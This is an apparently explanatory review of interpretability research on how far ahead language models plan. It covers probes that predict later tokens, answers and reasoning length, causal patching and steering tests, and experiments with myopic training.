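The trained matrices $A$ and $B$ compress the hidden state $h$ to 256 numbers and expand it again. GeLU is a smooth function that pushes negative values towards zero, so the probe isn't linear. $L$ is the model's own output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the trained vector $e_\delta$ specifies which of the next eight tokens to predict. With small changes, the same design predicts the total length of the reasoning or the final answer.

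The researchers chose twelve tasks in three groups. Each task has a small set of possible answers, such as "even" and "odd" or the letters of a multiple-choice question. For the maths problems, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote plausible wrong options. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off and on.

| Task | What the model has to do | Guessing | Thinking off | Thinking on |
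|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit steps** | | | | |
| Parity | Say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times | 50 | 47 | 81 |
| Cycle | Say whether a list of arrows connects two points | 50 | 45 | 97 |
| Subsum | Find the last digit of the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers | 10 | 8 | 95 |
| **Implicit steps** | | | | |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 20 | 49 | 98 |
| MATH | Solve competition maths problems | 20 | 39 | 98 |
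| AIME | Solve harder competition problems | 20 | 33 | 77 |
| MuSR | Draw conclusions from a long story | 20 | 56 | 66 |
| Zebra | Solve logic puzzles | 17 | 51 | 90 |
| **Knowledge** | | | | |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer everyday questions | 20 | 78 | 82 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions from 57 subjects | 25 | 79 | 91 |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about a story or article | 25 | 93 | 97 |
| GPQA | Answer expert science questions | 20 | 43 | 64 |

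The other model was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that Xu and colleagues trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. Its chains of thought averaged about 1,300 characters, compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B, and it got 98% of the Parity questions right. The researchers treat its horizon as an upper bound, because a model trained on a task should reason more predictably. The bound is doubtful for models in general, since several studies find stronger signals of later text in larger models.

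### The answer to a counting problem

Parity gives the clearest result. The model receives a string of 5 to 100 digits and usually goes through it one digit at a time. After the 7B model had counted the next-to-last digit, the probe gave the model's final answer a probability of 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94 at the same point.

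The task itself partly explains the sharp jump. In the example Xu and colleagues print, the target digit fills 18 of the 41 places, so each further digit has almost an even chance of changing the answer. Even a model with a perfect count up to the next-to-last digit would be close to guessing. To do better, it would have to process the whole string in advance, which Qwen3-32B can't do, since its answers without thinking are no better than chance.

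The probe therefore shows that the model doesn't hold an early answer that it can't give when asked directly. The probe can't show whether the model has planned its procedure, such as going through the digits in order and then stating the result, because it predicts only "even" or "odd".

In Cycle, the probability of the answer also stayed flat until the model had followed the arrows to the target or back to where it started. In the maths and logic examples, the probe generally became confident only near the end of the reasoning.

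### Early hints on knowledge questions

On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens of thinking. Qwen3-32B gets almost four in five of these questions right without thinking, so one pass through the prompt is often enough to find the answer. Cox and colleagues likewise found that yes-or-no answers were easy to decode in advance when models hardly needed to reason. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* also cites a 2026 study that decoded answers to easy MMLU questions early.

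Xu and colleagues call this early signal a "gist" and argue that it doesn't come from a precise plan. They compared the probe's best early guess with the model's direct answer, given with thinking turned off. On almost every task, the early guess was less accurate than the direct answer, and both were usually less accurate than the answer after thinking. If the model had fully worked out its answer before thinking, the early guess should have matched the direct answer.

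But the comparison may understate the signal. When a model has to answer immediately, its later layers prepare an answer token, whereas at the start of a chain of thought they prepare an opening such as "Okay". The probe also had few training examples from that position. The researchers kept only 5% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning tokens for training, from at most 4,000 problems per task. If they sampled evenly, the training data included the first token of at most about 200 responses per task. A probe trained only on first tokens might detect a stronger signal.

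Even a rough signal can show when thinking is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues let the model write five tokens of thinking and measured how widely the probe spread its probability over the 20 possible answer tokens:

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i \log p_i$$

This normalised entropy is 0 when the probe assigns all the probability to one answer and 1 when it assigns equal probability to all 20. If it fell below 0.1 at any of the five positions, they stopped the thinking and had the model answer directly. Qwen3-32B skipped its thinking on 16.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 12.4% of the MMLU questions, but on none of the Parity, Cycle or maths problems.

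Across all twelve tasks, the model skipped 2.8% of its chains of thought and lost 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. The skipped chains came mostly from tasks with short thinking, so if each had the average length for its task, the method would save only about 0.7% of the text. The 7B model skipped 13.3% of its chains of thought and lost 0.47 points.

### The next few words

Predicting the exact words to come is harder than predicting an answer, because a probe for the answer only has to choose among a few options. For the 7B model, the next two tokens were each among Tele-Lens's five best guesses more than half the time, and accuracy generally declined towards the eighth token. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B. Accuracy held up over longer distances only on tasks such as Parity and Cycle, where the 7B model's reasoning follows a fixed pattern. In Cycle, for example, the model writes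 a numbered list of arrows, so much of the next line's format is predictable from the lines above. Xu and colleagues don't report how well a predictor that sees only the text would do.

An earlier paper, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a single hidden state in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, can be used to predict the token after the next one. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New", and the same hidden state might also encode "York". Linear maps from a middle layer predicted the second token about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that uses only how often one token follows another. The best method predicted it 48% of the time. It inserted the hidden state into a separate run of the model, after a prompt of trained vectors, and let the remaining layers process it.

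Pal and colleagues measured that figure only at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Their best method also received the true tokens in between, so the hidden state didn't have to supply them. Accuracy was 95% where GPT-J gave its next token a probability of at least 90%, but 26% where that probability was below 30%. Names made up of several tokens were no easier to predict than other text, with an accuracy of 44%.

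The study tested no further than the third token after the next one. As Nainani and colleagues point out, the designer of such a probe chooses the distance in advance, so this limit doesn't measure how far ahead the model plans. Ma and Rui tested longer distances, using linear probes on general text in three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency.

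Their probes may have missed a faint signal, because a linear map from Llama-3.1-70B's hidden state to its whole vocabulary has about a billion weights, and they trained it on roughly 100,000 tokens. But in rhyming couplets, where the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, the same kind of probe could predict that word from the state at the break far better than it could predict the eighth token ahead in ordinary text. The first line already limits the choice of rhyme, so the model has much less left to decide.

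### When the length is visible in the prompt

Xu and colleagues also used the states at the start of the reasoning to predict its total length. The correlation between predicted and actual length was unstable and often low on most tasks. Parity and Subsum were exceptions, but on both tasks the model goes through the input one item at a time, so a longer input leads to longer reasoning. The probe could succeed on these tasks just by detecting prompt length.

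Cycle removes this shortcut. The model follows arrows from one point until it reaches another, so the length of its reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are, which can't be determined from the number of arrows in the prompt. The probe's predictions were poor on Cycle.

These results seem to contradict Sheng and colleagues, whose linear probes predicted thinking length on MATH with correlations above 0.8. The experiments differ in two ways that could explain the gap:

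- **Training.** Sheng and colleagues trained their probes on one dataset and at the exact position they tested, the token that opens the thinking. Tele-Lens had to cover twelve tasks and every position in the reasoning, with few examples from the start.
- **Visible clues.** MATH problems range from easy to very hard, and their topic and wording give away part of the difficulty. This makes MATH more like Parity than like Cycle, since the prompt shows roughly how much work there will be.

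If the second explanation is right, both results can be correct. A model's early states would contain a forecast of length when the prompt reveals how much work is needed, but not when that becomes clear only by doing the work. The results of Merzouk and colleagues on school maths fit this account, since their probe predicted length better than word counts did but was still off by 42 tokens on average. To test which explanation is right, researchers could train a probe like the one Sheng and colleagues used on Cycle problems that all have the same number of arrows. If it predicted length well, the failure of Tele-Lens would more likely be due to its training.

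### Grammar and path-finding

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared horizons between tasks without training a probe to predict later text. They trained small transformers from scratch, then compressed all the hidden states from the prompt, except those of the last layer, into one of 256 codes. They also compressed the last-layer state behind each generated token into one of 64 codes. By counting how often the codes occur together, they estimated the mutual information between them:

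$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This quantity is zero if the prompt's code $a$ gives no information about the later code $b$, and it grows as $a$ narrows down what $b$ can be.

On text generated from a formal grammar, the information about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its starting value by ten tokens ahead. It fell just as quickly in a model more than twice as large. It stayed high on a path-finding task, where the prompt listed the connections in a small network and the model had to write a route from node 1 to node 2. When the route passed through two other nodes, the model's states on the prompt contained more information about the second than about the first.

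Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might. A simpler explanation is that the networks make the second node easy to find. The goal has only two connections, both on correct routes, so the model can look for node 2 in the list and read off its neighbour. As with the length of Parity's reasoning, the information is nearly explicit in the prompt.

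Longer routes with four intermediate nodes give better evidence, because this shortcut reveals only the last of them. The information stayed fairly high along these routes too. But the task was harder, and a model with ordinary training found a complete correct route only 60% of the time, compared with 85% for a model that had also learned to predict two tokens at once.

Each network contained two correct routes, and the early states don't seem to single out one of them. On the short version, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route the model didn't write as with a dead end. On the long version, the ratio was about 1.5. The model may be working out which nodes could lead to the goal before it chooses among them.

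The researchers divided the information in each task by that task's highest value, so their curves show how quickly the information fades but not how much there is. The compression also discards most of the detail in the hidden states, possibly including information about distant tokens.

### Model size and the choice of probe

Larger models seem to plan further ahead when the task requires it. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The planned word comes right after the article, and even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several tokens ahead.

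Ma and Rui measured how much better a probe predicts the rhyme from the line break than from the first word after it. In Google's Gemma-3 family, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Hanna and Ameisen also describe a 2025 finding by Jack Lindsey and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model from Anthropic, represents a rhyming word before starting the line and generates the earlier words to fit it.

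The measured planning horizon also depends on the method used to measure it. On the grammar task, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained ordinary probes to predict later tokens from the prompt's hidden states, and the probes clearly beat chance only for the next token. Mutual information in the same setting declined gradually with distance. They argue that a probe's score depends partly on how variable its target is. A probe can perfectly predict a target that never changes, even though the hidden state contains no information about it.

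The best method of Pal and colleagues has the opposite risk. It runs the hidden state through the rest of GPT-J, which may be powerful enough to compute the later words itself, so the method's advantage over the linear maps doesn't show that those words were already in the state.

### Horizons compared

The table sets the main results side by side. The distances come from different models and probes, so they are only a rough guide.

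| Property | How far ahead probes could read it | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words of ordinary text | Fewer than 8 tokens | Ma and Rui | Few training examples for very large probes |
| Rhyming word | About 8 tokens | Ma and Rui | One kind of text |
| Kind of event in a story | The next event, about 60 words | Jung and colleagues | Broad categories |
| Subject of a paragraph | One paragraph, from the break before it | Pochinkov and colleagues | The prompt often supplies the subject |
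| Length of an ordinary answer | Hundreds of tokens | Merzouk and colleagues | Large errors |
| Length of thinking | Thousands of tokens on MATH | Sheng and colleagues | No comparison with the question's wording |
| Answer to a question that needs little reasoning | The whole chain of thought | Cox and colleagues | No comparison with the question's wording |
| Answer to a problem that needs explicit steps | About one step | Xu and colleagues | The tasks rule out an early answer |

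Models generally plan the broad properties of a response further ahead than its exact details. This doesn't require much foresight, because many different texts share the same length, subject or answer. For example, it can be certain that a letter to a landlord will mention the boiler while the letter's eighth word is still undecided.

Random sampling makes planning harder to detect with a probe. If a model could continue a sentence in ten equally likely ways, no probe could reliably predict the word it will write eight tokens later, even if the model had prepared for all ten. Xu and colleagues partly allow for this by counting a prediction as correct if any of the probe's top five guesses is right. Ma and Rui had their models always choose the most probable token, so randomness can't explain why their probes failed at eight tokens.

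## When is a readable plan not one that the model uses?

Zhang and colleagues probed hidden states at the first token of a response, found that the probe's predictions correlated highly with the response's final length, and concluded that the model had "implicitly decided on the response length". Many probing studies similarly infer a decision from a successful prediction. This inference can be wrong because the probe detects only a word that the model is about to write, or because the model holds the information but never uses it.

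### The next word instead of the decision

Suppose a model reasons about the deadline in the letter to the landlord and is about to write that thirty days would be too long. Its hidden state must favour "thirty" at that moment, because that word comes next. A probe for the model's choice of deadline could detect "thirty", although the model will write fourteen days in the letter.

Hyojung Han, Jongmin Kim and Seung-Hun Jeon studied such moments in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which the model must pick one of several candidates, for example by following a chain of rules. Each candidate appears once, in the same role and at a random place, so the wording doesn't reveal which one is right. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

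The researchers kept only correct responses in which the model named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. They took the hidden state at the token just before that wrong name and trained two probes on it, one for the candidate the model would name next and one for its final answer. Both probes score each candidate $k$ by

$$s_k = (U x) \cdot (V a_k)$$

where $x$ is the normalised hidden state, $a_k$ is the model's own representation of the candidate, and the trained matrices $U$ and $V$ compress each to four numbers. The candidate with the highest score is the prediction. With $K$ candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds $1/K$ of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that merely ruled out the right one would succeed $1/(K-1)$ of the time, and the researchers used this stricter baseline for it.

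| Model and task | Next name: accuracy | Next name: baseline | Final answer: accuracy | Final answer: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 0.705 | 0.211 | 0.166 | 0.173 |

The last row is weaker evidence because it includes positions after the model had already named the right answer. It includes them because too few responses on that public reasoning task met the original condition.

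In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe could easily read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe was right 18% of the time, which is chance. It was right 39% of the time four tokens before and 86% one token before.

Probe scores from the end of a chain of thought therefore need particular care, including the near-perfect ones that Esakkiraja and colleagues reported for tool calls. Probes at the end of the prompt are less prone to this problem because the words that follow are usually an opening such as "Okay", which doesn't contain an answer.

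### The opposite result on exam questions

Han and colleagues also found a case where the model's final answer was much easier to read than the option it was about to mention. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU with thinking turned on, and this time the probe combined the hidden states from all of the thinking so far. The researchers tested the probe wherever the model was about to mention an option other than its final answer. At one layer, the probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 23 percentage points for the next letter and by 63 points for the final answer.

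The probe predicted the model's answer rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. It already beat the baseline guess by 40 points at positions before the model had mentioned any option. Repeating the most recently mentioned letter would have gained only 18 points, so the probe wasn't just copying recent text.

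Some of the gap comes from the labels. The final answer stays the same throughout a response, but the next letter keeps changing, so it is harder to predict. Even someone who knew every next letter in advance would be right only 58% of the time if they had to give one letter per question.

The model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed between the two experiments, so the researchers can't tell which change reversed the result. To find out, they ran two models on both tasks with the same method, but the DecisionDepth runs produced no usable results. In an exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B also showed a more readable final answer on MMLU, so the model is probably not the main cause. The task could be the cause, because models have to work through a DecisionDepth puzzle, while Xu and colleagues found that they can answer many MMLU questions without reasoning. The probe could also draw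 on arguments that the model had already written, so its success doesn't show when the model settled on an answer.

Han and colleagues tried to test causation on DecisionDepth, without much success. They first steered the hidden states in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate. To check the method, they steered at the place where the model writes its answer, and none of 400 answers changed. A method that fails there can't show whether an earlier state affects the answer, so they drew no conclusion.

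They then replaced the state just before one candidate's name with the state just before another candidate's name in the same response. The model named the second candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This confirms that the state controls the next name, but the state just before a word has to contain whatever the model needs to write that word. The researchers ran this test after the first had failed, and they label it exploratory.

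### Information that the model does not use

A model's hidden states can contain information about rhyme that the model apparently doesn't use. Probes can read a couplet's rhyme at the line break. To test whether models use it, Ma and Rui wrote pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the model on one line, replaced a hidden state with the matching state from the other, and counted how often the couplet's second line rhymed with the last word of the other first line.

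The table shows the results of replacing the states at every layer, either at the last word of the line or at the line break.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to a change at the line break. In the others, the rate was between 0% and 7%. Ma and Rui suggest that a probe could still succeed at the line break in these models because, if the line break attends to the rhyming word, its state will contain information about the rhyme even if no later computation uses it. These models seem to get the rhyme from the word itself.

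In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stops changing the rhyme at around layer 30, just as patching the line break starts to change it. Patching the line break at a single layer produces the other rhyme at most 63% of the time. Five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break account for most of this effect. Passing only the changed rhyme through these heads produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, while randomly chosen heads had no effect. The main patching results come from five pairs of lines, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The difference between the models is much larger than this uncertainty.

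The near-zero results are slightly weaker evidence than they look, because replacing the line break leaves the first line's last word in place. A model that uses both might follow the word when they conflict. Blocking attention to that word while the model writes the second line would show whether the line break alone can supply the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on one of Dong and colleagues' main findings, that a probe can predict which animal a model will introduce in the next sentence of a story. They repeated the probing and got similar scores for Llama-3-8B, with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced the pre-generation state at every layer with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Every model tested wrote that other animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the original animal didn't change.

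Because the researchers replaced all the layers, the result can't be due to choosing the wrong layer. But the model might store the choice at several positions in the prompt, and then replacing only one would not be enough. Hanna and Ameisen think planning is unlikely here because the words before the animal are so generic. In one story the model introduces "a small, curious fox", but the same adjectives could describe many other animals.

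### Correctness that steering does not improve

Steering can also fail when a probe works well. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, with three million parameters, on an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine some of six numbers to reach a target, and it can write "BACK" to abandon a failed attempt. It solves 71% of the puzzles.

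Early in the response, a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the final answer would be right, and its AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then looked for a direction that would make the model more accurate, trying the probe's weights, the average difference between states from correct and incorrect attempts, and a vector trained to make a valid final answer more likely.

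None of the steering methods helped consistently. In the main comparison on 256 puzzles, steering one set of attention heads with the average difference corrected five answers and spoiled four. The trained vector corrected five and spoiled three, and steering every head with the probe's weights corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering more often changed more answers, mostly for the worse. It also changed how long the responses were and how often the model backtracked, so the directions did affect the output, though not in the intended way.

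Nwadike and colleagues conclude that a direction can be decodable without being useful for steering, but the model may still use such a direction. A state that indicates that an attempt is failing doesn't contain the right calculation, so strengthening or weakening it may not help the model find one. The model could still use that state to decide when to go back. A better test would be whether removing the signal makes the model persist with failing attempts.

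### Controls that separate the explanations

No single control covers both problems, because some test what the probe reads and others test what the model does with it.

Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict which multiple-choice option a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would discuss next. The probe was right 79% of the time, but a probe trained on shuffled labels was still right 43% of the time, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some letters are more likely than others. The researchers didn't count this result as support for their main claim.

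A text-only baseline tests whether the hidden state adds information beyond the prompt's wording, but beating that baseline doesn't show that the model uses the information.

**Planted signals** test whether a probe could find the information if it were there. Han and colleagues added a representation of the correct candidate to the DecisionDepth states and retrained the probe. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on the final answer was 98% with the full signal, 32% with a tenth of it, 25% with about a thirtieth and 22% with nothing added, so the probe would have found even a fairly weak signal of this kind. But the model could encode its answer in a different direction, which this control wouldn't reveal.

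As a comparison for steering, Cox and colleagues used random directions of the same size. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions may have little to do with anything the model computes. Esakkiraja and colleagues used a stricter comparison, a direction taken from a real but unrelated task.

**Patching between matched prompts** uses states that the model produces itself instead of artificial pushes. If the prompts differ in only one respect, as with "fright" and "fear", a change in the output is easier to interpret. Ma and Rui also replaced the state at the last word with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and neither replacement produced the other rhyme. Patching still mixes two runs in a way that wouldn't occur naturally, and the researchers accept that information inserted this way might affect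 the output even if the model doesn't normally use it.

**Removing the signal from an ordinary run** addresses that last problem most directly. Hanna and Ameisen did this for the choice between "a" and "an". They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into separate features, to find features for the coming word, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where it was needed. It had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models tend to write anyway. Setting the same number of random features to zero occasionally did some harm, but much less.

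Strengthening the "accountant" features had a much weaker effect when all the other features were frozen. So these features work partly through other features that favour "a" or "an", which is consistent with a model preparing the article for the coming word. Removing a signal may change little even if the signal normally matters, because the model may have another route to the same output.

### When a probe finds nothing

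The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that the information is absent. Han and colleagues could easily have made it when they tried to compare two tasks. For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth with thinking turned on, only 2 of 12 probes for the next name reduced their error on the training data. Yet a simpler probe had read the next name almost perfectly from the same model with thinking turned off. The failure probably has more to do with the probe or its training than with the model, and the researchers refused to treat it as evidence that the information was absent.

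A larger probe doesn't always predict better on new examples. The same researchers trained four probes of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million parameters, to read the final DecisionDepth answer from states before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training examples rose with probe size from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new examples stayed between 16% and 19%, around chance, so the extra capacity only helped the probes memorise.

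When a probe finds no signal, researchers can check whether that result is informative by planting a signal and seeing if the probe detects it. When Han and colleagues looked for the answer to MMLU questions at the end of the prompt, their first probe couldn't find a planted answer, so they discarded the attempt as uninformative. They then changed how the probe represented the four options. The new version found an answer planted at a tenth of full strength 88% of the time, but found the model's own answer only 27% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A strong signal of the planted kind is therefore unlikely at that layer and position, though the model could still represent its answer in another form or place.

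### Which findings have passed which tests

The table covers the main findings about length, answers and content, with two word-level findings for comparison. A dash means the named studies report no such test.

| Finding | Beats a text-only predictor | Effect exceeds that of a random change | Changing only the early state changes the outcome | Removing the natural signal changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
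| Length of an ordinary answer (Merzouk and colleagues) | Yes | – | – | – |
| Yes-or-no answer before reasoning (Cox and colleagues) | – | Yes, but barely in a reasoning model | – | – |
| Tool call before thinking (Esakkiraja and colleagues) | – | Yes | – | – |
| Tool call without thinking (Gong and colleagues) | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Subject of the next paragraph (Pochinkov and colleagues) | – | – | – | – |
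| Kind of event next in a story (Jung and colleagues) | Yes, narrowly | Yes in OLMo, no in Gemma | – | – |
| Animal in the next sentence (Dong and colleagues; Hanna and Ameisen) | – | – | Rarely | – |
| Rhyming word (Ma and Rui) | – | Yes in Gemma-3-27B | Only in Gemma-3-27B | – |
| "An" before a planned noun (Hanna and Ameisen) | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The best-supported cases are those in which the model plans the shortest distance ahead. "An" comes immediately before the planned noun, and a tool call without thinking is the next thing the model writes. For the length of answers or thinking, the only evidence that the signal has any effect comes from steering throughout the response.

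## Is a model trained to predict one token at a time short-sighted?

Although a language model predicts one token at a time, training adjusts the computation at each position partly to help with later tokens. Experiments suggest that small models prepare little for later tokens and that larger ones prepare more. In AI safety, however, "myopia" usually means that an agent gives no weight to outcomes beyond its present step. Early signals of a response's length or answer are very weak evidence of whether a model is myopic in this sense.

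### How later tokens shape earlier computation

During training, a model reads a text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, and training changes the model's weights to lower the total loss. Let $h_i$ be a hidden state at position $i$, below the last layer, and $\ell_j$ the loss at position $j$. The signal that adjusts $h_i$ is

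$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i}$$

The first term comes from predicting the next token. The sum comes from all the later predictions, which depend on $h_i$ because later positions attend to position $i$.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post by the pseudonymous janus (2023), makes this argument. One of its examples is that a model starts retrieving facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as it reads the name, even though the next word is almost certainly "is".

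Wu, Morris and Levine's two explanations give different reasons why the model retrieves "Paris" in this example. Under pre-caching, training on the sum in the formula led the model to prepare for later sentences, while under the breadcrumbs explanation, "Paris" already helps a little with predicting the next word. Removing the sum from training would stop pre-caching but not breadcrumbs.

### Training without the signal from later tokens

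In what Wu and colleagues call myopic training, the model can still attend to earlier hidden states, but training no longer adjusts those states to reduce the loss at later positions. The myopia gap is how much worse a myopic model predicts than an ordinary one.

They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. If the switch is off, it has to output $x_n$. If it is on, it has to output

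$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

Computing ten sines in one step is hard for a small model, so it does better to compute $\sin(10\,x_n)$ at position $n$ and store it, even though the value isn't needed at that position. The table gives the error of two-layer models, scaled by how often the switch is on. A model that always output zero would score 1.26.

| Switch on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
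|---|---|---|
| 1% of positions | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The myopic models barely learned the task. When the switch was on at 1% of positions, there was about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that none of the next ten positions needed a given sine, but the ordinary model still learned to compute it in advance. Linear probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer, and the sines of earlier numbers only after the second.

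The gap was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch on web text. The average loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the true next token a probability about 11% lower at a typical position. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit that the ordinary model got from earlier tokens, without being trained to prepare for later ones, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

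A small gap could still result from a large trade-off, if the ordinary model lost a lot of accuracy on current tokens and gained slightly more on later ones. To check, the researchers trained another model to predict only the current token, using the finished ordinary model's states for earlier tokens. Its loss was 3.26, only about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gave up little on current tokens to improve its predictions of later ones.

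The gap grew with model size in fine-tuned Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The informal experiments in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* showed the same trend. Myopic training reduced performance very little at 117 million parameters and more as models approached 1.5 billion, though the post gives no figures.

Both parts of Wu and colleagues' evidence on language probably understate pre-caching in current models. The researchers cut every text to 64 tokens, so a model could not prepare for anything further ahead, such as the third paragraph of a letter. The Pythia models also started from ordinary pretrained versions, which may already have had features built for later tokens.

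### Shared weights as another source

Weight sharing is another reason, besides preparation and coincidence, why a state might contain something irrelevant to the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) point out in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* that a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a computation helps at position 50, the model will tend to carry it out at position 10 too, whether or not it is useful there.

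They tested this on models trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes can read the state of some squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. The researchers split each training update into the part due to predicting the next token, the part due to predicting later tokens that passes through position $i$, and the rest, which reaches position $i$ only through shared weights. The next-token part had no clear effect on how well the model represented these squares. The later-token part helped, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 3.05, and shared weights probably helped more, with an interval of 2.93 to 9.91.

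In small models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a far larger gap than GPT-2's. This is surprising if the gap grows with model size, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. They used different texts, and by their description Rofin and colleagues also blocked learning in the weights that prepare earlier states for attention, while Wu and colleagues let those weights learn.

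Probes predicted parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from the myopic and ordinary models. Pre-caching mattered most for a token's position in the original story, which the model had to infer because each excerpt started at a random point. A model needs similar information to estimate how much of a response remains, so this is weak evidence that length signals come partly from pre-caching.

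The researchers also studied Gemma 2 2B without retraining it. They removed one feature at a time from the hidden state at position $i$ and measured how much each later prediction changed:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Here $d_j$ is the change in the predicted probabilities for token $j$. A high $Q$ means the feature mostly affects predictions of later tokens. Features with very high or very low $Q$ were more often related to code and other formal text.

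They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The maps relied more on features with low $Q$ than on those with high $Q$. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models' ability to predict later tokens comes from breadcrumbs rather than planning.

That conclusion is reasonable for the next few words of ordinary text, but the experiment didn't test length, answers or paragraph subjects. It also shows why the usual probes, which look for particular later tokens, can find nothing even when a model has prepared a good deal for them. A stored sine, or a record of which brackets are open in a program, can be essential later without resembling any particular later word.

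### Planned words and model size

Myopic training measures how much preparation improves predictions overall. Hanna and Ameisen (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) instead test causally whether a model plans a particular word and chooses the words before it to fit. The table summarises their results for Qwen-3 models.

| Task | What the model has to prepare | Result by size |
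|---|---|---|
| "A" or "an" | The article before an unstated noun | Over 80% of "an" cases at 14B; none at 0.6B or 1.7B |
| "Is" or "are" | The verb before a number, as in "Now there is 1" | All correct from 8B; mostly wrong on "is" below that |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | The article before an unstated noun | "La" improves with size but never exceeds 60% |
| Chinese measure words | The counting word before a noun | Swapping the planned noun's features gives the expected word in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the best |
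| Rhyming couplets | A line that leads to a rhyme | About 60% rhyme at 14B, but the line isn't clearly written to fit the rhyme |

The smaller models failed on "is" because they didn't prepare the verb. They worked out the right number but then wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The Chinese result is weaker because it comes from only ten sentences.

Hanna and Ameisen traced how the models find a rhyme in couplets. In the larger models, features that detect the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which supplies the rhyming sound. Strengthening the features for another sound at that point switched the rhyme in about 40% of cases in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. But the second line written under steering led into the new rhyme no better than the original line did, so the models chose a rhyme early without arranging the line around it.

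The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. The researchers took features that favour a specific upcoming word, such as "dream", and strengthened them while the models wrote stories. Sometimes a model wrote "had a recurring dream", where the earlier words lead up to "dream". But even the 14B model wrote coherent text that contained the word and adapted to it in only about 10% of cases.

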